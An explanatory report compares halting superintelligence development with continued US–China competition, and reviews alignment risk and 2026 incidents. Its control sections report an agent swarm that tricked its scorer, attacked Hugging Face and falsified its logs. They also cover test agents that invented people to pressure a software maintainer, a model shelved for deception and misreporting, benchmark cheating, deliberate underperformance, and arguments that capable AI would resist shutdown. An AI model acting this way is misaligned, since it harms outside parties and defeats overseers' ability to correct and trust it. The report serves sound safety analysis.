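# Prevention and continued competition as strategies for managing advanced AI risk

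## The two strategies and the terms of the dispute

Companies in the United States and China are building artificial intelligence (AI) that does a growing share of the intellectual work people do, including designing the next AI system. Several of them openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Many researchers, and the heads of some of these companies, think such systems could do catastrophic harm, and some think they could cause human extinction.

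Governments and developers can respond to this danger in two broad ways. Under prevention, states stop all actors from building superintelligence, or systems near it, until stated conditions are met. Under continued competition, developers keep building more capable AI while they and their governments try to stay ahead of rivals and manage the risks. Several proposals fall between the two, and much of the debate within the industry since the summer of 2026 has been about these.

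Until recently, this was a debate among specialists. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Connor Martin gives three reasons why it has spread. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to the US company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that users had tried to get its Claude models to help with research that could be used to build bioweapons. And more people now use AI daily and see for themselves how capable it is.

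### What the main terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is well beyond that, but lawmakers and campaigners define it differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns systems that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, sets a lower threshold. A system need only "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or be easy to modify so that it does. That definition would cover AGI, but the institute's would not. The definition that Common Dreams quoted in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* requires a system to exceed humans across most domains,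 so the sponsors' own threshold is not quite fixed. President Trump has added to the confusion by ordering the US government to use "super intelligence" in its documents where it used to write "artificial intelligence".

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them any longer. The Hugging Face attack was a small and recoverable case of something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable swarm that behaves as badly. He thinks such a swarm could within 6 to 12 months take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk grows with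 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full recursive self-improvement might make loss of control more likely.

In misuse, unlike in loss of control, the system does what its user wants, but the user wants to do harm. Fear of misuse by an authoritarian state is the chief argument for competing, while fear of losing control is the chief argument for stopping. People who agree on every fact about the technology can therefore still choose opposite strategies if they weigh the two dangers differently.

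The last term is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014 to mean a superiority great enough for one actor to dominate the world. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that advocates of racing rarely use the phrase but describe much the same thing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) of "decisive economic and military advantage", and Amodei wrote the same year of "robust military superiority".

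### Prevention as a plan

Prevention relies mainly on states, which forbid the development of AI above some level of capability or computing power. The strategy succeeds if nobody builds superintelligence before the conditions for building it are met. An enforced stop of this kind is called a halt. A pause is weaker because a company or state adopts it voluntarily and can end it at will.

The best-known public demand for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute has counted more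 than 71,000 signatures. The coalition could be this broad partly because the text is only one sentence long. It does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or who would judge when scientists have reached a consensus.

Sanders and Casar proposed a national ban in the United States on 23 September 2026. Their bill would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department has rules and review procedures in place. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone builds despite the ban. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Some employees of the leading companies endorsed the bill, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't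 be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won a majority, which improves the prospects of some AI law, though Trump keeps his veto, as the Italian site Punto Informatico observed in *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

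A national ban binds only developers within reach of that nation's courts. Sanders and Casar would therefore commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against development elsewhere. Supporters of a treaty halt start with an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival, has drafted one under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI insists that development itself must be restricted worldwide and that rules on deployment alone are not enough. His argument is especially strong for loss of control, since a system can escape from the laboratory that trains it before anyone offers it for sale.

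These variants also differ in whether they end. The institute's prohibition cannot end until someone meets a test. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence is permanent, though their pause on lesser systems is temporary. Defenders of a permanent prohibition need not say what proof of safety would satisfy them, but they must either hold that no future advance in safety would make superintelligence worth building or trust a later Congress to repeal the law in time.

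### Continued competition as a plan

Under continued competition, companies build advanced AI, and governments help them or at least don't interfere. The strategy succeeds if one's own side stays ahead without a catastrophe. It has a lightly regulated form and a state-led form.

The Trump administration favours light regulation. The three parts of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, aim to speed up innovation, build more infrastructure, and promote American leadership in AI diplomacy and security, partly by exporting the full American "technology stack" of chips and models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", although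 the rest of his speech suggests he meant AI in general.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a state-led "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that the commission had cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, such a programme could start a race for AGI between the two countries.

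Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of May 2026, sets out the case for competing in more detail. It runs as follows:

1. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may free them from that need. It therefore matters a great deal which political system builds the most capable models first.
2. Computing power is the most important ingredient, and democracies have far more of it. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% of the aggregate computing power of the US chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.
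3. Chinese developers nevertheless trail by only several months. They smuggle chips, rent export-controlled chips in data centres abroad, and use distillation, which means training a model on the harvested outputs of a better one.
4. If the United States closes these routes now, it may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. China would then match the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030.

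Anthropic also argues that a long American lead would improve safety. When rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead would relieve that pressure and give the US government more influence over safety practice in China. These benefits depend on American developers keeping control of what they build and using the extra months for caution. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors, which is a reason to check its figures but doesn't affect the logic of its argument.

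Mateusz lists four assumptions behind the stronger version of the strategy, in which the United States races for decisive advantage. AI that confers such an advantage must be possible in principle. It must be good, other things being equal, for the United States to have it. The United States must be able to get it soon enough to justify the investment. And the attempt must still be America's best option after rivals have reacted, whether by starting a similar project or by striking first. This last assumption matters most and is the easiest to overlook, because a country can finish ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced. Anthropic's version assumes less. The company rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and describes a continuing contest in which a lead brings influence over rules and norms.

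### Positions between the two

The middle course favoured within the industry is to slow the development of frontier models, the most capable at any given time. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately (quoted in Fortune 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, strongly endorsed the request. He stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees wanted only to have mechanisms ready for later use and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

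Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. In 2023, he had thought one made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to work on safety. His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check what it does. Second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic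 immediately committed to the first step. Amodei was explicit that "pacing does not mean halting". According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also said that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, so the restrictions on chips should stay.

The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him within a day. This was a shift for Sam Altman of OpenAI, who warned the US Senate in May 2023 that regulation might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Public agreement has not removed the incentive to defect. Axios wrote in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that no single company can risk slowing down alone. Martin adds that many in the industry believe somebody will sooner or later invent whatever can be invented, so an indefinite stop looks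 impractical to them and a slower pace looks like the most they can get.

On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance. The speed limit might be a 60- to 90-day wait before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the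 AI Futures Project object to case-by-case approval itself. They argue that nobody knows how to tell reliably what a model could do in future, so such approval may only give dangerous work official permission.

In the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* Mowshowitz answers that the first reason counts only against a halt that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite stop that included every relevant party. This is a good question because it separates two disagreements that usually appear together. People who would favour such a stop object to prevention only as impractical, so a workable treaty could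 persuade them. Those who would still oppose it are relying on the benefits of AI and the belief that it can be built safely, which no amount of verification would address.

Other proposals do not limit the pace of AI development. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks AI dominance. Advocates of resilience want societies to become better at withstanding attacks and accidents, and AI can help with this. Anthropic says the makers of Firefox used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Resilience is compatible with both prevention and continued competition but replaces neither. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America. It also recommends that the US government use its talks with China to draft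 guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures, which would keep a later agreement possible while competition continues.

### China's stated position

Chinese officials have endorsed neither a halt nor a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and he called for open and inclusive development. Xinhua, in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), presented this as a reply to calls for a slowdown. The News International, in *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), tied it to Amodei's demand for continued limits on chip sales and to his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Because the essay called for both a slowdown and chip limits, Guo's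 words are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a slowdown without those limits. UA.News, in *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*, reported that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI a common asset of humanity and urged countries not to form closed blocs.

State advisers spoke more plainly at a forum in Hong Kong, which the Free Press Journal covered in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI. He would still restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern close to Amodei's about recursive self-improvement. Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked research institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace and incident reporting to be mandatory. Panellists saw room for cooperation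 through the AI risk dialogue and the incident channel that the US and Chinese governments announced after Trump and Xi Jinping's September summit. The status of both is unclear, and senior officials from the two countries do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November.

### What each strategy assumes

Prevention and continued competition both depend on how the same six matters turn out.

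| Matter | Prevention assumes that | Continued competition assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| Control | developers cannot yet control superintelligence and may not learn to in time | leading developers can keep control while moving at competitive speed |
| Lead | a state that gives up its lead loses less than it risks by racing | the leader can stay ahead long enough to gain safety or influence |
| Deterrence | states can enforce a halt without starting a war | rivals will not answer a growing lead with sabotage or attack |
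| Rivals' conduct | the main rivals will stop if others stop | rivals would go on building whatever the leader did |
| Verification | parties can detect a secret project early enough to act | checks on a halt would fail or come too late, while export controls hold |
| Cost and end | the delay costs less than the danger avoided, and any exit condition is one that developers can meet | the benefits of advanced AI, and of reaching it first, outweigh the added risk |

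## Whether developers could control the systems they build

A country that builds superintelligence first benefits only if the system does what that country intends. If nobody can control it, that country is in as much danger as its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but a superintelligence that had escaped human control could take that place instead.

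People who argue about control often fail to distinguish three claims: that developers can control today's systems, that they will be able to control AGI, and that they will be able to control superintelligence. Success at one level is limited evidence about the next, because overseers can usually catch and correct a system weaker than themselves but may not even notice what a much stronger one is doing.

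Both strategies require developers to control today's systems, since neither would get rid of them. Continued competition also requires them to control AGI, because that is what they are competing to build. A state racing for decisive advantage must be able to control superintelligence as well. Anthropic's milder version of competition, in which a lead brings influence over rules and norms, avoids this last requirement only if competition slows or ends before superintelligence arrives.

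Supporters of prevention argue that nobody can yet show how to control a superintelligence and that building one to find out would be too dangerous. Their argument does not require control to be impossible. If somebody did show how to control one, their main argument for a halt would fail, though people could still object to any one company or state owning a superintelligence.

### Why control could fail

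Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward outputs that score well on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to score well. Second, developers may get the right behaviour for the wrong reason, because many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. For example, a coding agent that has learned to write working software and one that has learned to make the tests pass look identical until they can edit the tests.

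Testing may not expose such differences, because frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A system that passes may therefore behave well only during tests.

The argument about resistance to correction is more theoretical. Whatever a system's goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more resources. A capable enough system therefore has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it is neither conscious nor hostile to people. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it on. In their view, people could stop it only before it reached that level. They also foresee a standoff in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI predicts that people will try to shut it down, and each side has an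 incentive to act first.

There is already evidence that current systems use tricks to obtain reward and recognise when they are being tested. There can be no direct evidence yet that a superintelligence would resist shutdown with determination, and the argument that it would depends on the system pursuing some goal consistently over long periods. Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at sound moral views by itself. Others doubt that intelligence leads to any particular morality, and a system could recognise what is right without acting on it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought the evidence did not justify great confidence either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it does not.

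### How developers might achieve control step by step

Some people who fear misalignment think it may be solvable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed how it might be solved technically in a September 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*. A leading proposal is to let AI do more and more of the alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describe and criticise this plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

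The plan begins with an agent that is not scheming, meaning that it does not pursue a hidden objective. Human researchers and many copies of this agent work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, and they estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming either. If that probability is high enough, they deploy the successor, which helps to align the next model. As long as each step is small, each model may be able to do the research needed to align the next, so researchers would not have to go straight from aligning today's systems to aligning superintelligence.

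Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this idea in August, with two of the three working at Anthropic or in its fellows programme. They picked ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip per attempt. They continued for up to 48 hours. The researchers measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

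share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The overall score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so it fell to zero if a method left any benchmark no better than before. Methods that significantly damaged general ability were disqualified.

On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to multi-turn audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was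 the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so agents can be useful without being better than people.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to the step-by-step plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found some 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A weaker model can therefore do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least when the gap in ability is small and people have already defined the failures.

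Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about the parts of alignment research that no benchmark can score. These include judging whether good test results mean that a model is safe in the world, and combining many pieces of evidence into one verdict. Suppose that five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned model. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they all share one blind spot. AI agents that do this research with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share blind spots. Developers also train them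 to win human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that human reviewers overlook. Even honest agents could therefore lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

Other sciences recover from such mistakes by trying again, but in alignment a developer may deploy the dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. The plan also requires a series of correct judgments. If each of ten judgments had an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time. One wrong judgment need not be fatal if people discover it in time, but discovering it in time becomes harder as the models improve.

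Chen and colleagues largely accept this. They chose measurable failures partly because work on these is safer to automate, and they warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, since the harder failures may show up only in work that lasts days. The workforce itself may also be a problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, mentions a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Developers can use another model if this one is merely bad at them, but deliberate underperformance would undermine the plan's first requirement.

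### What agents did in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented failure of control so far. OpenAI was running a benchmark of hacking tasks with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

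Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The trouble usually began with agents that had received impossible tasks because of a flaw in the benchmark. They looked for a general way to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and they seem to have launched the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale.

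A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* noted that one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another commenter criticised OpenAI for its very restrictive terms of access. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes where OpenAI withheld anything important. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and OpenAI's planned remedies were outside the investigation's scope. METR has since called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's fixes would remove the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without answers to those questions, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the attack was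 a passing defect of some models or a regular result of how companies train agents.

Later the same month, AISI saw related behaviour in models from two companies. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

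Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents picked up what it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and these figures shouldn't be read as a rate of 8%. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse and allowed internet access, a combination that the public versions of these models don't have. Some agents had wrongly worded tasks that seemed impossible within the rules, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI can't yet say how far the agents took the situation for fiction. But some misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. No agent tried to break out of AISI's own test environment. The worst attempts failed mostly because people were vigilant, and AISI admits that the margin was sometimes narrow.

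OpenAI found a related weakness in a model before releasing it. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less inclined to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent in scope with letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI has published no failure rates to show how large the problem was. The episode shows that a newer model can be both more capable and less controllable, and that a developer can notice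 this in time to withhold it. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so the setback delayed the series by weeks.

Anthropic assesses its own models much more favourably. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports that the company had judged an earlier and more capable model, Fable 5, to pose "very low alignment risk" and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the accompanying qualification that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. Mythos 5's misconduct in AISI's tests began the day after the card was published, but it does not refute the rating, which concerned another model and ordinary safeguards. Still, Anthropic was judging its own product, and any such judgement relies partly on tests that a model may recognise as tests.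 *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly argues that the card for that earlier model sometimes draws more reassuring conclusions than its evidence supports, although nothing in it shows the model to be unsafe.

### From current systems to superintelligence

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. He says the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to seize power. He also argues that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. In Planned Obsolescence's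 *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

The missing elements can equally support a more hopeful reading. The agents were trying to pass a test, and many had tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Developers can repair benchmarks, monitor agents more closely and train them to respect limits. Chen and colleagues have shown that training can quickly reduce several of the relevant failures.

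The agents' modest aims would be more reassuring if a desire for power were a separate trait that developers could try not to train in. But the argument about shutdown implies that it grows out of pursuing any sufficiently long and difficult task, in which case July's agents may have lacked ambition only because their task was small. Investigators found that agents used deception and collective action to get a test score, which gives this view some support. That finding doesn't show whether a system running a company or a laboratory for months would come to treat its human overseers the same way.

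Successes with current models are no easier to extrapolate. The automated researchers could try hundreds of methods because a failure in a small model harms nobody, whereas the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave no chance to try again. Rendall and colleagues discuss a question from the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, we cannot conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is fair, but it weakens confident predictions of disaster as well as confident dismissals. The 2026 evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that today's agents reliably stay within bounds when they have wide access and weak supervision. It supports some optimism about AGI if developers move in small steps and stop when a model gets worse. For superintelligence, it mainly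 shows which problems a developer would have to solve first.

### What experts estimate

Published probabilities differ partly because they refer to different events. The survey figures below come from Rendall and colleagues. The figures for Hinton and for Christiano in September come from La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Christiano's later figure comes from his November lectures.

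| Date | Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | survey of 2,778 AI experts | AI can outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047 | 50% |
| 2023 | same survey | power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, emerges by 2043 | 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance |
| December 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction within thirty years | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% |
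| November 2026 | Paul Christiano | AI takeover, if developers build as fast and as easily as they can | "something like a coin flip" |

The survey is the broadest source but also the oldest, and neither of its questions is about the probability of catastrophe. An AI system might seek power, for example, but fail to get any. Hinton and Christiano address catastrophe, but they are two individuals whose views attract attention partly because they are alarming, and their estimates don't come from a tested model. Christiano's two estimates are consistent because one covers only three years, while the other has no deadline and assumes that nobody restrains the developers.

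That assumption makes the coin flip especially relevant here. Choosing between strategies requires knowing how the danger changes with what governments and companies do, and most published figures lump all possible policies together. Christiano thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later, but he has not called for a permanent halt.

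### Competitive pressure and safety work

A developer that spends another month on testing falls a month behind its rivals, while everyone benefits if the testing prevents a disaster. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect a race to weaken both companies' safety practices and governments' rules. If they are right, the chance that developers can control their systems depends partly on the strategy chosen, because developers who could align AGI in ten years of patient work might fail in three years of racing.

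Campaigners say this has already begun. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI dismantled the team that judged whether its models had reached dangerous thresholds. The company had just said it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. This looks bad, but companies reorganise for many reasons, and the report alone doesn't establish that less of the work is getting done or that competition was the cause.

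AISI's experience is in some ways more troubling because AISI sells nothing and is not competing to build better models. It had long accepted the risk of giving tested agents internet access, and concedes that it did not reconsider this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Careful organisations can fall behind because capabilities change so fast, even if nobody deliberately takes shortcuts.

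OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side, as are the pauses in training that followed some of the incidents. Commercial pressure did not force the company to release a model it considered unsafe. Users' dislike of agents that lie about their work or exceed their instructions may have helped. Developers have a commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice, but much less reason to look for failures that would appear only in far more powerful systems.

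Defenders of competition reply that leading developers learn the most about safety, and there is good evidence for this. Only Anthropic could have let its researchers experiment on an unreleased version of Opus 4.8, and METR could reconstruct the July attack only because OpenAI opened its records. Amodei's objection to a slowdown in 2023 rested on much the same idea. A developer that stopped competing would lose its chance to study the newest failures.

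But this argument supports having advanced models to study, and it has little bearing on how quickly anyone should build the next ones. Researchers still don't know what in the training of July's agents made them willing to attack an outside company, and they could investigate that for a long time without a more capable model. Faster development gives them new problems before they understand the old ones. The argument is stronger against a halt years ago, when there was little to study, than against one that begins now.

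### Controlling the systems that already exist

If states pursued prevention by freezing development at the level of late 2026, businesses and governments would continue to run GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and any other models below the limit. The agents that misbehaved in July ran on the kind of model that a freeze would leave in use. A developer that withholds a model from the public may also keep using it internally.

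A halt would, however, make the technical task easier in one important respect. Developers could find and correct faults in a fixed set of systems through trial and error, without a new and less familiar model arriving every few months. Trial and error works reasonably well when mistakes are survivable, though Bowkis and colleagues consider it unavailable for superintelligence. AISI has already begun making such corrections, with tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It now designs evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

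During a halt, users would still discover new ways to combine existing models and give them better tools, so a halt lasting decades would need safeguards with some margin of safety. Supporters must also set the limit low enough that people can control every system below it. Christiano thinks an out-of-control AI swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and could even succeed. If existing systems turn out to be capable of that, a freeze at the present level would come too late, and states would also have to restrict or withdraw those systems.

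## How long a capability lead lasts and what it buys

Staying ahead is worth the risk of competing only if four conditions hold. The lead must exist, last while rivals copy, steal and invent, and translate into military or economic power. It must also be long enough for the leader to use part of it for safety work without falling behind. A country needs less power to influence rules and norms than to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but both require a lasting lead. Both also require time for safety work, unless the country's developers are already sure they can control what they build.

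### What the measurements compare

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates models on one overall scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so it can measure a lead by how many months ago the leader had the follower's current score. It also compares closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed and open-weight models on hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for the same comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* instead uses the Arena, which turns people's votes between models into chess-style ratings.

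| Source | Who leads whom | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | US over Chinese models, since 2023 | general capability | 7 months on average, varying from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | closed over open-weight models, since January 2026 | general capability | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| AISI | closed over open-weight models, mid-2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | closed over open-weight models, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
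| Stanford HAI | US over Chinese models, March 2026 | voters' preferences | 39 points, or 2.7% |

How far open-weight models trail the best models is a different measure from how far China trails the United States. People often confuse the two because the best open models are mostly Chinese, but Chinese companies also keep some models closed, and American companies release some open ones. In Stanford's March ratings, the best open model, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the leader by 49 points, while the best Chinese model of any kind trailed by 39. A country's best model is at least as good as its best open one, so China cannot be further behind than its own open models. Epoch's figures of 7 months for China and 4 months for open models do not contradict this, because they cover different periods and the gap was relatively small in early 2026.

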